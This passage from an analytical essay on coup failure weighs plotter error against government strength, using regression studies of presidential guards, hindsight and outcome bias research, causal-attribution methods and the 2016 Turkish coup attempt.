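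Differences in army strength between countries with and without counterweights probably do not explain the statistical result, since De Bruin found only weak correlations between military strength and either counterbalancing or coup success. In a book note from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), the reviewer praised the theoretical explanations but wanted to see how the results for coup success would change with other indicators of counterbalancing.

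Matthews estimates the effect of one kind of counterweight, the presidential guard. He took 387 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017 from Powell and Thyne's data, of which 193 succeeded, and used news reports, biographies and scholarly accounts to determine whether the plotters had captured the leader. He counted a leader as captured if the plotters held him at any point, even if he later escaped or, like Avril, was soon freed by his guard. He did not count leaders whom rebels surrounded but never detained.

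Matthews then estimated two sets of logistic regressions, which predict the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The controls included whether a general led the coup, the army's size and funding, national income, democracy and the Cold War.

| Predicted probability | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| Coup succeeds, without and with capture of the leader | 25% | 84% |
| Plotters capture the leader, without and with a presidential guard | 56% | 28% |
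| The same, for coups led by generals | 69% | 39% |

A presidential guard roughly halves the plotters' chance of capturing the leader. Generals do better than other plotters, but a general facing a guard has a smaller chance than the average plotter who faces none.

The two effects can be combined in a rough calculation, assuming that guards affect the outcome only through capture and that estimates from one set of regressions apply to the other. Without a guard, the chance of success is 0.56 × 0.84 + 0.44 × 0.25, or about 58%. With a guard, it is 0.28 × 0.84 + 0.72 × 0.25, or about 42%. In the slip model, a guard raises the average number of fatal slips from about 0.55 to 0.87, an increase of about 60%. This is substantial but far smaller than the tenfold difference in the invented example. A guard is only one part of a defender's strength, so the full difference between a weak government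 and a strong one is probably larger.

Two of Matthews's cases show the mechanism. In November 1960, rebel officers in Saigon attacked the palace of President Ngo Dinh Diem. They took the army headquarters and closed the airport, but gunfire from Diem's guard kept them out of the palace. The delay gave two loyal divisions time to reach the capital and surround the rebels. In August 1975, junior officers in Dhaka attacked the residence of President Sheikh Mujibur Rahman. He had a militia of some 30,000 men but no presidential guard. Rebels besieged the militia in its stations, met no organised resistance at the residence and killed him there. A coder might well blame the Saigon plotters for failing to take the palace quickly, but the Dhaka officers avoided that failure without having to get past a guard.

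These estimates are observational, so cause and effect may be hard to separate. A leader may be easy to capture because his army has already deserted him, in which case capture is partly a sign that the coup is winning. Matthews found no significant relationship between the number of counterweights and coup success once he had accounted for capture. He suggests that counterweights may matter mainly through what they do during the coup. The data on counterweights cover fewer attempts, so any effect is harder to detect.

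His estimate for guards applies only to those that stay out of the plot, because he excluded attempts that the guards had helped to plan. The exclusion is reasonable, but it removes the cases in which the guards themselves were the threat. Niger's President Mahamadou Issoufou had his guard commander, General Abdourahmane Tchiani, build the unit into a powerful force because he believed it would protect him from coups. ADF's *Niger Coup Underscores Dangers of Presidential Guards* (2023) describes how Issoufou's successor, Mohamed Bazoum, inherited Tchiani and the guard, reportedly against his will. They overthrew him in 2023. A ruler who wants to know how much safer a guard will make him needs to include the risk that it will overthrow him.

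### Coups that nobody attempts

Strong defenders may also deter coups. Plotters who expect to lose have good reason not to act, and the datasets don't include coups that nobody attempted.

Suppose a hundred groups consider a coup against each of the two invented governments. All of those facing the weak government attack. Of those facing the strong one, 90 judge their chances correctly and give up, while ten misjudge them and attack. The record will show about 18 failures against the weak government and nine against the strong one, but it will omit the strong government's greatest achievement, the 90 coups it deterred. The strong government therefore accounts for only a third of the recorded failures, whereas it would have accounted for more than four fifths if every group had attacked.

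Because of this selection, failures against strong defenders will also include an unusual number of overconfident plotters. The ten groups that attacked the strong government did so because they misjudged it. If they could have known better, attacking was itself a plotter error, whatever went wrong afterwards. Error will therefore look more important than it would if everyone who wanted to attempt a coup had tried.

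How far this happens depends on what plotters stand to gain and lose. Qi sets out the usual calculation. A plotter who values success at *B* and loses *C* if he fails will act when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, where *p* is his chance of success. Rearranged, this becomes:

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

If *B* and *C* are equal, as Qi assumes, he needs better than even odds. If failure costs three times what success is worth, he needs more than 75%. But the calculation gives no cost to doing nothing. An officer who expects to lose *A* if he stays loyal, perhaps because he is about to be purged, will act when:

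*p* > (*C* − *A*) / (*B* + *C*).

With *B* and *C* both at 1 and *A* at 0.5, an officer will attempt a coup if its chance of success is above 25%. A government that frightens its officers can therefore provoke attempts that are likely to fail.

De Bruin's evidence suggests that counterbalancing sometimes does this. According to The Strategy Bridge's review, she found that it does not deter coup attempts, and that creating a new counterweight raises the risk of one in the following year. The increase came from new militias and intelligence services, while new presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant relationship with attempts. One explanation is that the army resents a new force that competes with it for money and status. Another is that rulers create counterweights when they already have reason to fear a coup, and De Bruin acknowledges that her data cannot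 rule this out.

Other researchers disagree about deterrence. Powell concluded in his doctoral dissertation that coup-proofing, the general name for such measures, is effective in preventing coups. Albrecht, in *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, studied the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013 and found that the number of coups had declined over time, but that a ruler's risk of being overthrown in one stayed constant during his time in office, even in coup-proofed autocracies. Plotters there tended to strike just after a change of ruler or when a long-serving ruler had become a lame duck. This timing is another source of selection, because a government may be strong for twenty years and face its only coup attempt in a year when it is weak. Data on attempts would then include only the weak year.

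If De Bruin is right that counterbalancing does not deter coup attempts, the record is not missing many attempts against counterbalanced governments. The argument from selection then has to rest on other kinds of strength, such as popular support or a united army, which may deter plotters without giving them a new grievance.

### A statistical model of who attempts a coup

Qi tried to measure selection with data on 491 coup attempts between 1950 and 2023, of which 245 succeeded. The raw figures are suggestive of selection. The attempt rates in the table are calculated from Qi's counts of attempts and country-years (one country observed for one year).

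| Type of regime | Attempts per 100 country-years | Share of attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 2.3 | 52% |
| Monarchy | 2.4 | 56% |
| Dominant party | 3.2 | 54% |
| Personalist | 7.7 | 44% |
| Military | 17.2 | 48% |

Military regimes face coup attempts more than five times as often as dominant-party regimes, but the success rates differ by only about five percentage points. Selection could explain this. If plotters everywhere wait until their chances are reasonably good, they will wait longer under a stronger government, and the attempts they do make will succeed about equally often. Judged by success rates alone, the regimes would then seem equally hard to overthrow.

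To test the idea, Qi used a probit model with sample selection, which links two equations. One predicts whether anyone attempts a coup in a given country and year, and the other predicts whether an attempt succeeds. Each has an error term for influences missing from the data, such as a secret split in the army. The model estimates the correlation between the two error terms, ρ. If ρ is positive, the unmeasured conditions that encourage plotters to act also help them win, as one would expect if plotters know something about their chances that researchers do not.

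The estimate of ρ was 0.709, which would be a strong correlation, but its p-value was 0.445. Data with no correlation would produce an estimate at least that far from zero nearly half the time. The model therefore neither establishes selection nor rules it out. Military and personalist regimes were significantly more likely than dominant-party regimes to face attempts. Most coefficients in the outcome equation were not significant, which Qi takes as support for the view that plotters act only when they expect to win. But they could also be insignificant because the data were too noisy, or because regime type had little to do with how well a government resists.

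Separating the two equations usually requires a variable that affects whether people attempt a coup but has no direct effect on whether it succeeds. Qi uses the number of previous coups. But rulers who survive a coup often change their defences afterwards, and *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) examines how a failed coup affects counterbalancing. Past coups may therefore affect the next outcome directly. Qi also found no substantial effect of previous coups on attempts, so the variable does little to separate the equations even if it has no direct effect on success. That may be one reason why the estimate of ρ is so uncertain.

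The hypothesis that plotters require at least a 50% chance also fits the data less well than it first appears. If every plotter had judged his chances correctly and refused anything worse than even odds, the average success rate would be above 50%, and probably well above, but it was 49.9%. Some plotters must have overestimated their chances or accepted poor ones, and Qi allows for both. In Venezuela, all thirteen attempts failed. If each had an even chance of success, the probability of that would be 1 in 8,192. Such a run is less surprising in the most extreme case from a long list, but bad luck is still an unlikely explanation.

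Matthews also checked for selection, because plotters who see a guard at the palace may decide not to attack. He estimated a two-stage model of coup attempts and leader capture, and reports that his main results held in nearly all alternative tests. His finding that guards make capture less likely is therefore better supported than any estimate of how many coups strong governments deter.

### Errors that would be fatal against almost anyone

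One objection to the slip model is that it makes the effect of every mistake depend on the defender, when some mistakes seem bad enough to ruin a coup against any defender. If the plotters' troops go to the wrong city, or their only commander tells the president's brother about the plan, it hardly matters how good the presidential guard is.

The model can include such errors. Suppose that, besides their ten ordinary slips, plotters make an average of 0.3 gross errors, which are fatal against any defender. The chance of success is then e^(−(*mq* + 0.3)), or 61% against the weak government and 10% against the strong one. About 26% of plots contain a gross error in both countries. But those plots make up 66% of failures against the weak government and only 29% against the strong one, where most plots without a gross error also fail. If such errors exist, coders should look for them first among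 failed coups against weak governments.

Matthews's figures give the objection some support. Even without a presidential guard to face, plotters had a 44% chance of failing to capture the leader. Other defences or luck may explain some of those failures, but the plotters' own mistakes probably caused some too. Plotters who captured the leader still had a 16% chance of losing.

The same figures also show how hard it is to name an error that is fatal everywhere. Coups that failed to capture the leader still had a 25% chance of success, even though Luttwak's handbook treats him as the first objective, which would make his escape about as serious a mistake as plotters can make. Even the gross errors imagined above are fatal only if the defender can exploit them. The president's brother has to pass on what he heard, and the president has to believe him and find troops who will obey.

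## Hindsight and the blunders of successful coups

Anyone who looks for a fatal error in a failed coup already knows how the coup ended, and that knowledge can distort the search in two ways. Hindsight bias makes a known outcome seem more foreseeable than it was. Outcome bias leads people to judge a decision by its result, even when they know everything the decision-maker knew, so they may judge the odds correctly and still call a sensible gamble a mistake because it failed.

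### How the outcome changes the verdict

The best-known experiments on hindsight bias date from 1975. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of the original paper, Fischhoff (2003) describes giving students in Israel a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. One group estimated the probability of four possible outcomes without knowing which had occurred. Four other groups read the same account with an extra sentence presenting one of the outcomes as the actual one. Each group read a different outcome, so three of the four read a false one.

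Fischhoff ran the experiment six times and made 24 comparisons between students who believed that an outcome had happened and students who had no information about the ending. In all 24, those who believed it had happened rated the outcome as more probable, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In one run, students who did not know the outcome put the chance of a British victory at 34%, and those who believed the British had won put it at 57%.

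The supposed outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The account mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won gave this much more weight than students who believed the Gurkhas had. Similarly, the small number of officers behind the 1989 plot against Noriega looks like a weakness because they lost. If they had won, historians might have credited it with keeping the plot secret.

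In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and the average difference was still 9.2 points. In a third, students who knew the outcome guessed the estimates of others who did not, and the difference was 8.7 points. Coders face much the same task when they judge plotters.

Later research suggests hindsight bias is real but modest. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. At that size, a typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of people who don't. The effect was smaller for real-world events and case histories than for general-knowledge questions.

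Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a register of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between judgements made with and without knowledge of the outcome. We therefore can't assume that hindsight badly distorts every account of a failed coup.

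Even a modest bias can change a historian's verdict in a close case. The colonel in the earlier invented example had a 60% chance of success if he moved that night, and a 40% chance of failure. A historian who overestimated the chance of failure by Fischhoff's average of 10.8 points would put it at about 51%, and the chance of success at about 49%. If the colonel needed better than even odds, the historian would wrongly judge a reasonable gamble to be a mistake.

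The evidence for outcome bias is stronger. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, told participants the relevant probabilities so that hindsight could not easily affect them. In the first of five experiments, 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (inexcusable). In one case, a physician's decision to perform a heart operation that kills 8% of patients scored 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died. When asked, seven of the last eight students said outcomes should not count, but those seven still gave better ratings to decisions that turned out well.

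Another experiment asked students to judge decisions about gambles, where the decision-maker could have no private information. A man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his decision 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. A historian who knows that the colonel had a 60% chance of success could likewise call him reckless because he failed.

The bias extended to judgements of competence. In the fifth experiment, students read about a player who drew a card from a deck of unknown composition, put it back, and then switched to an ordinary deck for a second draw. Red cards won. Switching made sense after a black card, which suggested that the unknown deck had fewer red cards than the ordinary one, but not after a red card. Yet students preferred the player who won both draws to the loser, who had made the better decision. Of the 29 who read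 about the winner, 13 became more willing to let him choose for them, while 12 of the 29 who read about the loser became less willing.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart operation case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. They found a large effect, between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations. The effect was smaller, at 0.64 standard deviations, among people who said that outcomes should not count.

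Using the outcome is not always a bias, however. Baron and Hershey point out that when judges do not know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision. Coders are usually in that position, since plotters seldom leave a record of how they judged the odds. They can reasonably suspect an error when a coup fails, but may easily give the failure too much weight.

### Who writes the accounts

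Coders also depend on sources whose authors often have a reason to prefer one explanation. A government that survives a coup attempt can gain by crediting its own strength and popularity. SETA, a Turkish think tank, argued that the July 2016 attempt in Turkey failed mainly because of the combined efforts of the people, politicians, the government and state institutions.

Governments may also exaggerate how well organised the plotters were, because a disciplined conspiracy justifies more arrests. Institude's *Ten Years Later* describes how Turkish officials blamed followers of the exiled cleric Fethullah Gülen in the first hours, and later claimed that Gülenist officers had prepared an operation on his instructions. Jenkins, in *Post-Putsch Narratives and Turkey’s Curious Coup*, accepts that Gülenists may have had some part but sees problems with the claim that they alone were behind it.

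Prosecutors have a similar reason to emphasise planning, since they have to show that the defendants meant to overthrow the government, but they have less reason to ask whether the plan was any good. Trials do not remove hindsight either. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, note that the law in many countries requires a defendant to be judged only on what he could reasonably have known at the time, but that studies routinely find hindsight bias in such judgements.

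Defendants may prefer to describe confusion. According to HSToday's *The Unresolved Puzzle of Türkiye’s Most Contested Coup Attempt*, many of the officers on trial said they had mobilised against what they thought was a terrorist threat. Several others said they had believed they were helping to remove the government. If officers did not know they were taking part in a coup, the plot looks badly organised. Their accounts may be true, but guilty officers would also have reason to claim ignorance.

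Failed plotters who escape punishment may prefer to blame an informer or an ally who let them down rather than admit their own mistakes. If the coup succeeds, the plotters can present it as well planned, and they are less likely to face a court that asks what went wrong.

Other groups may have reasons to emphasise error. Alliance for Shared Values' *July 15 A Genuine Attempt for a Synthetic Coup* (2020), a report from an organisation linked to Gülen's movement, said the attempt appeared to show "remarkable incompetence". That description makes it harder to believe in the disciplined Gülenist conspiracy the government alleged. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey’s July 15 coup attempt was a false-flag operation* covers a later report in which the same organisation claimed the mobilisation was a false flag, an operation whose organisers make it look like someone else's work.

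Independent writers have trouble choosing between these accounts because important parts of the record are missing. War on the Rocks noted that nobody had explained what happened in the seven hours between early warnings of a coup and the plotters' first moves in Istanbul.

### Blunders in coups that succeeded

Lists of blunders drawn from failed coups, such as Singh's list of Guaidó's mistakes, lack a comparison with successful coups. The datasets cannot be used to make that comparison, but enough examples exist to show that coups can succeed even when the plotters blunder.

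In *Mission Implausible* (Small Wars Journal, 2025), Jonathan Powell and Salah Ben Hammou, who have investigated more than 500 coup events, describe blunders as common. They report that Muammar Gaddafi and his fellow conspirators got lost in 1969 on their way to seize power from King Idris of Libya, but still succeeded. The tank officers who could not find the presidential palace in Dhaka in December 1975 made much the same mistake, and their coup failed.

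Powell and Ben Hammou also cite Kenya in 1982, where an amateurish attempt failed through a "comedy of errors". In Venezuela in 2002, they write, conspirators toppled Hugo Chávez but failed to disarm the National Guard, and he soon returned to power. The Venezuelan case counts as a blunder in a successful coup under the Cline Center's definition, but not under Powell and Thyne's seven-day rule.

Powell and Ben Hammou chose these cases to make a point, so the cases cannot be used to estimate how common blunders are. An invented example shows why the rate of blunders among successful coups matters. Suppose that 50 of 100 coups fail, and accounts mention blunders in 80% of the failures and 60% of the successes.

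| | Blunder | No blunder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Succeeded | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

P(success given a blunder) = 30 / 70 ≈ 43%.

P(success given no blunder) = 20 / 30 ≈ 67%.

Learning that a coup contained a blunder lowers its chance of success only from 50% to 43%, so a blunder is weak evidence that the coup failed and even weaker evidence of why. Someone who studied only the failures, however, would find blunders in four out of five and might conclude that blunders usually ruin coups.

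The gap between 43% and 67% does not measure the damage done by blunders either. A strong government may hurry plotters into mistakes and then defeat them for some other reason. The accounts may also create the gap. If plotters blundered in 80% of both successful and failed coups, but accounts of the successful ones left out the blunders in a quarter of these cases, the recorded rate among successes would be 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%. This would produce the same table even though blunders had no effect on the outcome.

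However, a broad category can hide dangerous errors. If a particular error occurred in 20% of failures and only 2% of successes (also invented figures), a coup with that error would have a 9% chance of success. A commander who reveals the plan to the president's brother may have made such an error. Gaddafi's wrong turn suggests that getting lost is less serious, though a single case does not prove it.

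### The claim that Turkey's coup was staged

Some writers treat blunders as evidence that there was no real coup. In Small Wars Journal's *Rethinking the Narrative of Turkey’s July 15 Events* (2025), Mustafa Kirisci, Ibrahim Kocaman and Murat Balci, who all served in the Turkish armed forces, argue that the events of July 2016 were an intelligence operation to entrap suspected dissidents. They point out that the troops closed the Bosphorus Bridge in only one direction. They also find it suspicious that the alleged plotters bombed parliament, which alienated the public, and left President Erdoğan able to broadcast.

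Their case also rests on evidence other than clumsiness. More than 40 court cases have produced no written coup plan, whereas the officers who seized power in Turkey in 1980 had one and sent twelve copies by courier. The government dismissed more than 2,700 judges almost immediately, which suggests that it had prepared lists. The chief of the general staff and the head of intelligence declined to testify before the parliamentary commission on the events. Mehmet Eymür, a former intelligence chief, called the affair "a derailed MIT operation" (MIT is the Turkish intelligence service).

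Powell and Ben Hammou reply that Kirisci and his co-authors expect real coups to be far tidier than they are. The lack of a written plan does not surprise them, since Luttwak's handbook tells conspirators to communicate only by word of mouth. They add that a government willing to kill its own citizens in a staged coup could also have forged a plan. They think a real attempt that failed is a much simpler explanation, because a staged coup would have needed scores of soldiers willing to risk death or life imprisonment.

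They do not accept the government's whole story, but they think the attempt could have been real even if the government misrepresented who took part and how people died. Erdoğan could also have used a real attempt as an excuse for repression, as other leaders have done. Powell (2025), in *Turkey’s 2016 coup a False Flag Op?*, agrees that Erdoğan did this, and mentions that people were calling a recent coup in Guinea-Bissau a sham.

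On blunders alone, Powell and Ben Hammou have the better argument. If 80% of real failed coups contain blunders, as in the invented example, then finding one favours staging by at most 1.25 to 1 (1 divided by 0.8), even if every staged coup contains one. The dismissals and the officials' silence are harder to discount, but they could also mean that the government used the coup to carry out a purge it had already planned, or that it knew more beforehand than it admitted.

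Powell and Ben Hammou acknowledge that leaders sometimes let a plot go ahead in order to catch the conspirators in the act. In those cases, a leak has already given the defender time to prepare, and the plotters' blunders on the day may make little difference. A coder who sees only the bungled operation would wrongly attribute the failure to plotter error.

### Remedies and their limits

Telling coders to beware of hindsight is unlikely to help. Fischhoff concludes in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) that warnings have no discernible effect, but that helping people reconstruct past perspectives might help. Guilbault and colleagues likewise found that studies that tried to reduce the bias did not report smaller hindsight effects.

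Researchers can reconstruct how a coup looked beforehand by using evidence from before the outcome, such as plotters' messages, diplomatic reports and forecasts. Powell and Ben Hammou mention a forecast by Andy Beger and Mike Ward that ranked Turkey as the 11th most likely country to experience a failed coup in 2016. The forecast counts against the claim that a coup there was implausible, but it does not show whether a particular plan was sound. Evidence about plans is scarcer because careful plotters avoid writing them down. Researchers may have to rely on what the police found and prosecutors chose to release, which brings back the problem of slanted sources.

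Researchers could also hide the result from the coders by stopping each account just before the outcome, removing the names, and mixing successes with failures. They could then ask the coders which choices were worse than the available alternatives. The coders would be like Fischhoff's students who did not know how the campaign had ended. But the writers of the accounts did know the outcome, and may have mentioned a wrong turn in a failed coup that they would have left out if the coup had succeeded. Coders would also recognise famous cases, so the method would work best for obscure coups, which tend to have the thinnest records.

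To find out whether a blunder is more common in failed coups, researchers could match each failure with a success in which plotters of similar rank faced a similar government. But they could match only on differences that someone has measured. Two governments with equally large guards may look alike even if one guard is secretly ready to desert. Even with good matches, the comparison might show that plotters who get lost fail more often than those who don't, but it wouldn't show whether the officers in Dhaka would have won if they had found the palace.

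## What would have happened without the error

Lawyers use the but-for test to answer questions like the one about the officers in Dhaka. To decide whether an act caused a harm, they imagine the same events without the act and ask whether the harm would still have followed. The test looks like a good way to sort failed coups because a coder can consider each factor separately. The coder imagines the coup first without the plotters' error, then with the error but without the defender's strength, and asks each time whether it would still have failed.

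In many cases, however, both factors are causes. Suppose rebels surround a palace but leave one telephone line working, and the president uses it to summon a loyal regiment. The coup would have succeeded if the rebels had cut the line, because the regiment would not have come, but it would also have succeeded if the president had had no loyal regiment to call. A coder therefore cannot use the test to choose between the error and the defender's strength.

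The test can also rule out both factors as causes. In Haiti, the general's refusal and the guard's rescue of Avril might each have been enough on its own to end the attempt. If so, removing either one would not have changed the outcome, and by this test neither caused the failure, even though the account contains no other explanation.

### Necessary parts of a sufficient set

The philosopher J. L. Mackie, in his article *Causes and Conditions* (1965), explained how something can be a cause without being enough by itself. He imagined a house fire that experts trace to a short circuit. The short circuit caused the fire only in combination with other conditions, such as something flammable nearby and no working sprinkler. Those conditions would not have been enough without the short circuit, although a fire could have started another way, such as from an overturned oil stove. Philosophers call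 such a factor an INUS condition, short for an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition.

In the telephone example, the set includes the working line, the president who thinks to use it, the regiment that obeys him, and the rebels' inability to fight it off. Without any one of these, the rest would not be enough to defeat the coup. The error and the defender's strength are therefore causes in the same sense, and Mackie's account gives no way to rank them. The account doesn't settle the Haitian case either, because Mackie required that no other sufficient set be present for a factor to count as the cause on a particular occasion, and in Haiti there may have been two.

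Mackie also pointed out that people judge causes against a background they take for granted, which he called the causal field. This explains much of the disagreement about coups. A historian who compares several plots against the same president takes the presidential guard for granted, so the plotters' mistakes stand out. The guard is more noticeable to a political scientist who compares governments and assumes that plotters everywhere make a normal number of mistakes. Both may be right about the same coup, because they are answering different questions.

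### Shares that add up to more than the whole

Researchers might try to avoid the problem by measuring how much each factor contributes. Suppose they could repeat a coup many times, changing one factor at a time. These failure rates are invented.

| | No error | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Weak defender | 10% | 30% |
| Strong defender | 40% | 90% |

When plotters make the error against the strong defender, 90% of attempts fail. The researchers can then ask how many of those failures each change would prevent.

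Removing the error: 90 − 40 = 50 points, and 50 / 90 ≈ 56% of the failures.

Weakening the defender: 90 − 30 = 60 points, and 60 / 90 ≈ 67% of the failures.

The shares add up to 122% because some failures would not have happened without both the error and the strong defender, and these count twice. So it is true both that error caused more than half of the failures and that the government's strength caused two thirds.

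Even these ideal figures do not show how many failures needed both. Assume that removing the error or weakening the defender never turns a success into a failure. Out of 100 attempts in which plotters make the error against the strong defender, the 90 failures could then divide in either of these ways, or anywhere in between:

| What was enough to defeat the coup | Fewest needing both | Most needing both |
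|---|---|---|
| Only the error and the strong defender together | 30 | 50 |
| Either one alone | 0 | 20 |
| The error alone, but not the strong defender alone | 20 | 0 |
| The strong defender alone, but not the error alone | 30 | 10 |
| Neither (the coup would have failed anyway) | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 90 |

Both columns produce the four failure rates in the first table, but one includes 20 coups that failed because of an error that would have ruined them against either government, and the other includes none. Even with perfect experiments, which they don't have, coup researchers could know every failure rate and still be unable to say what decided a particular coup.

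A standard method makes the shares add up to 100%. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing the gains of a group of people who had worked together. Applied to the table, it starts with a weak defender and no error, where 10% of attempts fail, then introduces plotter error and a strong defender in both possible orders.

If the error comes first, it adds 20 points (from 10 to 30) and the defender's strength then adds 60.

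If the strength comes first, it adds 30 points (from 10 to 40) and the error then adds 50.

On average, the error contributes (20 + 50) / 2 = 35 points and the defender's strength contributes (30 + 60) / 2 = 45 points. Together they account for the 80-point difference between 10% and 90%.

The result depends on a convention for dividing the joint effect. The error alone adds 20 points and the defender's strength alone adds 30, which leaves 30 points that appear only when both are present. Shapley's method divides those 30 points equally, giving totals of 35 for the error and 45 for the strength. Dividing them in proportion to the separate effects would give 32 and 48 instead, and no fact about coups shows that either division is wrong.

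The answer also depends on how the analyst lists the causes. Suppose the strong defender has a presidential guard and a loyal police force, and neither has any effect without the other. If the analyst lists them separately, the method gives 30 points to the error and 25 each to the guard and the police. The defender's total rises from 45 to 50 although the failure rates have not changed. Shapley's method is a reasonable way to divide a bill, but it cannot show how much of a failure was the plotters' fault.

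### What a tally of causes leaves out

Coders who read accounts of real coups would produce a tally of failures by cause, which contains less information than the invented failure rates. Medical statisticians have long worked with similar data and call the problem competing risks. A patient who dies of heart disease cannot die of cancer later, so the number of heart deaths does not show how many people would live longer if doctors could cure heart disease.

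Suppose that, of 100 coups, 40 fail through error, 30 fail through opposition and 30 succeed. Assume for simplicity that the errors always happen before the government opposes the coup. The government therefore faces 60 coups and defeats half of them. The number that would have succeeded without errors depends on what would have happened to the other 40.

| Assumption about the 40 coups that failed through error | Defeated later anyway | Total successes without errors |
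|---|---|---|
| All would have met fatal opposition | 40 | 30 |
| They would have done as well as the other 60 | 20 | 50 |
| None would have met fatal opposition | 0 | 70 |

The same tally is compatible with any success rate from 30% to 70%. The middle row assumes independence, which means that plots that failed through error would otherwise have been as likely as the rest to be defeated later. There are reasons to doubt this assumption. The 40 coups would have met more opposition than average if strong governments hurry plotters into mistakes, and less if careless plotters mostly attack weak governments.

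Tsiatis (1975) proved a general version of this in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*. He imagined that each individual has a separate survival time for each cause of death, which is how long that person would live if it were the only danger. A coup would have two such times, one for failure through the plotters' errors and one for failure through opposition. The record contains only the shorter time and its cause. Tsiatis proved that, whatever pattern such records contain, some set of independent risks would reproduce it exactly. A statistical model that assumes independence can therefore fit the data perfectly even if the assumption is false.

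His worked example shows how large the mistake can be. He used two linked causes of death and let δ measure how strongly they are linked. With the other cause gone, the true chance of surviving the first cause until time *t* is:

e^(−λ*t*).

Someone who assumes independence would calculate it from the recorded deaths as:

e^(−(λ*t* + δ*t*²/2)).

With λ and δ both at 0.1, two of the values he used, the true chance of surviving to *t* = 4 is e^(−0.4), or 67%. The calculated chance is e^(−1.2), or 30%. The analyst has perfect records and makes no arithmetic mistakes, but greatly overestimates the danger of the first cause.

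Additional information about each case sometimes helps, but more data of the same kind would not, because nobody can test the assumption, as Statistical Horizons' *For causal analysis of competing risks* notes. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (Heckman and Honoré, 1989) established conditions under which measured characteristics of the individuals make the separate risks recoverable. Roughly, the characteristics have to change the two risks in different ways and over a wide range. For coups, that would mean finding something that makes plotters more careless without affecting how well the government resists. The usual measures, such as army size or regime type, probably affect both.

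### Rules for imagining a different outcome

Historians who study one coup closely have evidence that a tally lacks, such as the times of events and the orders that people gave. They still have to imagine what would have happened otherwise, and it is easy to imagine whatever suits one's argument. Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria for judging such claims in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996), on which University of Turku's *Squeezing Water out of Stones* (2020) is a commentary. In plain terms, they are:

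1. Clarity: say exactly what is different and what outcome is supposed to follow.
2. Logical consistency: make sure that the steps from the change to the outcome are compatible with one another and with the change itself.
3. Historical consistency: alter as few well-established facts as possible.
4. Theoretical consistency: rely on steps that agree with well-supported theories.
5. Statistical consistency: rely on steps that agree with well-supported statistical patterns.
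6. Projectability: work out what else would be true if the reasoning were right, and check it against other evidence.

The third, often called the minimal-rewrite rule, is that a counterfactual should change as little history as possible. Supposing that the rebels' helicopter had arrived ten minutes earlier fits this rule better than supposing that the president had been unpopular, which would change years of events before the coup and probably the plot as well.

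The second criterion requires the historian to consider how the defender would have responded without the error. If the rebels in the telephone example had cut the last line, the president might have sent a messenger. A historian who removes the error but assumes the government would have acted exactly as it did will make the error look more important than it was. The same applies when the historian imagines a weaker government, because plotters who knew of the weakness might have taken less care.

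### Turkey, July 2016

According to the Turkish authorities, the plotters planned to start at 3 a.m. on 16 July. An officer reported the plot to the intelligence service on the afternoon of the 15th, and the plotters, fearing discovery, moved the start forward to that evening, when people in Istanbul were still awake. DW's *Coup failure* (2016), an analysis published three days after the attempt began, states that the plotters achieved complete surprise. That may be true of the public, but it is hard to reconcile with the afternoon warning to the intelligence service.

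In DW's analysis, a mostly capable plot failed because of a few mistakes. Dozens of teams went out, captured the chief of the army staff and the heads of the air force, navy and gendarmerie, and took the army's headquarters. But the team sent for President Erdoğan missed him by minutes, and another became stuck in a battle at the presidential palace in Ankara, where the plotters appear to have underestimated the defences. They also left the prime minister and the interior minister free and were slow to seize private broadcasters.

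Most of these events also support the opposite reading. The plotters lost several hours of darkness because of the officer's warning, and the palace defenders held out. The police stayed largely neutral at first, then turned on the rebels when it became clear that Erdoğan was free. Mosques and members of the ruling party helped bring people into the streets.

DW suggests that the outcome might have been quite different if the helicopter team had arrived a few minutes earlier. This is a good counterfactual because it changes very little, and the conduct of the police gives a plausible reason why the president's capture would have mattered. It also agrees with Matthews's estimate that coups succeed far more often when plotters capture the leader, although that estimate averages across very different countries.

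Earlier Turkish history shows why Erdoğan's escape in 2016 was so damaging to the plotters. Esen (2020), in *Praetorian Army in Action*, describes how the officers who seized power in 1960 arrested nearly every prominent member of the government within a few hours, except Prime Minister Adnan Menderes. Their coup still succeeded. Esen notes that none of the governments that faced coups in that period mobilised the masses, as Erdoğan's did. Failing to capture the leader was therefore not enough to defeat a coup unless he could also reach millions of people and many of them were prepared to come out for him. That reach and support were part of the defender's strength.

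If the plotters had captured Erdoğan, the prime minister could still have called for resistance. Fewer people might have come out for him, or more might have come out because the president was a prisoner. According to DW's analysis, even if the plotters had won, they would have struggled to hold the country without a long and bloody conflict, because most of society opposed them.

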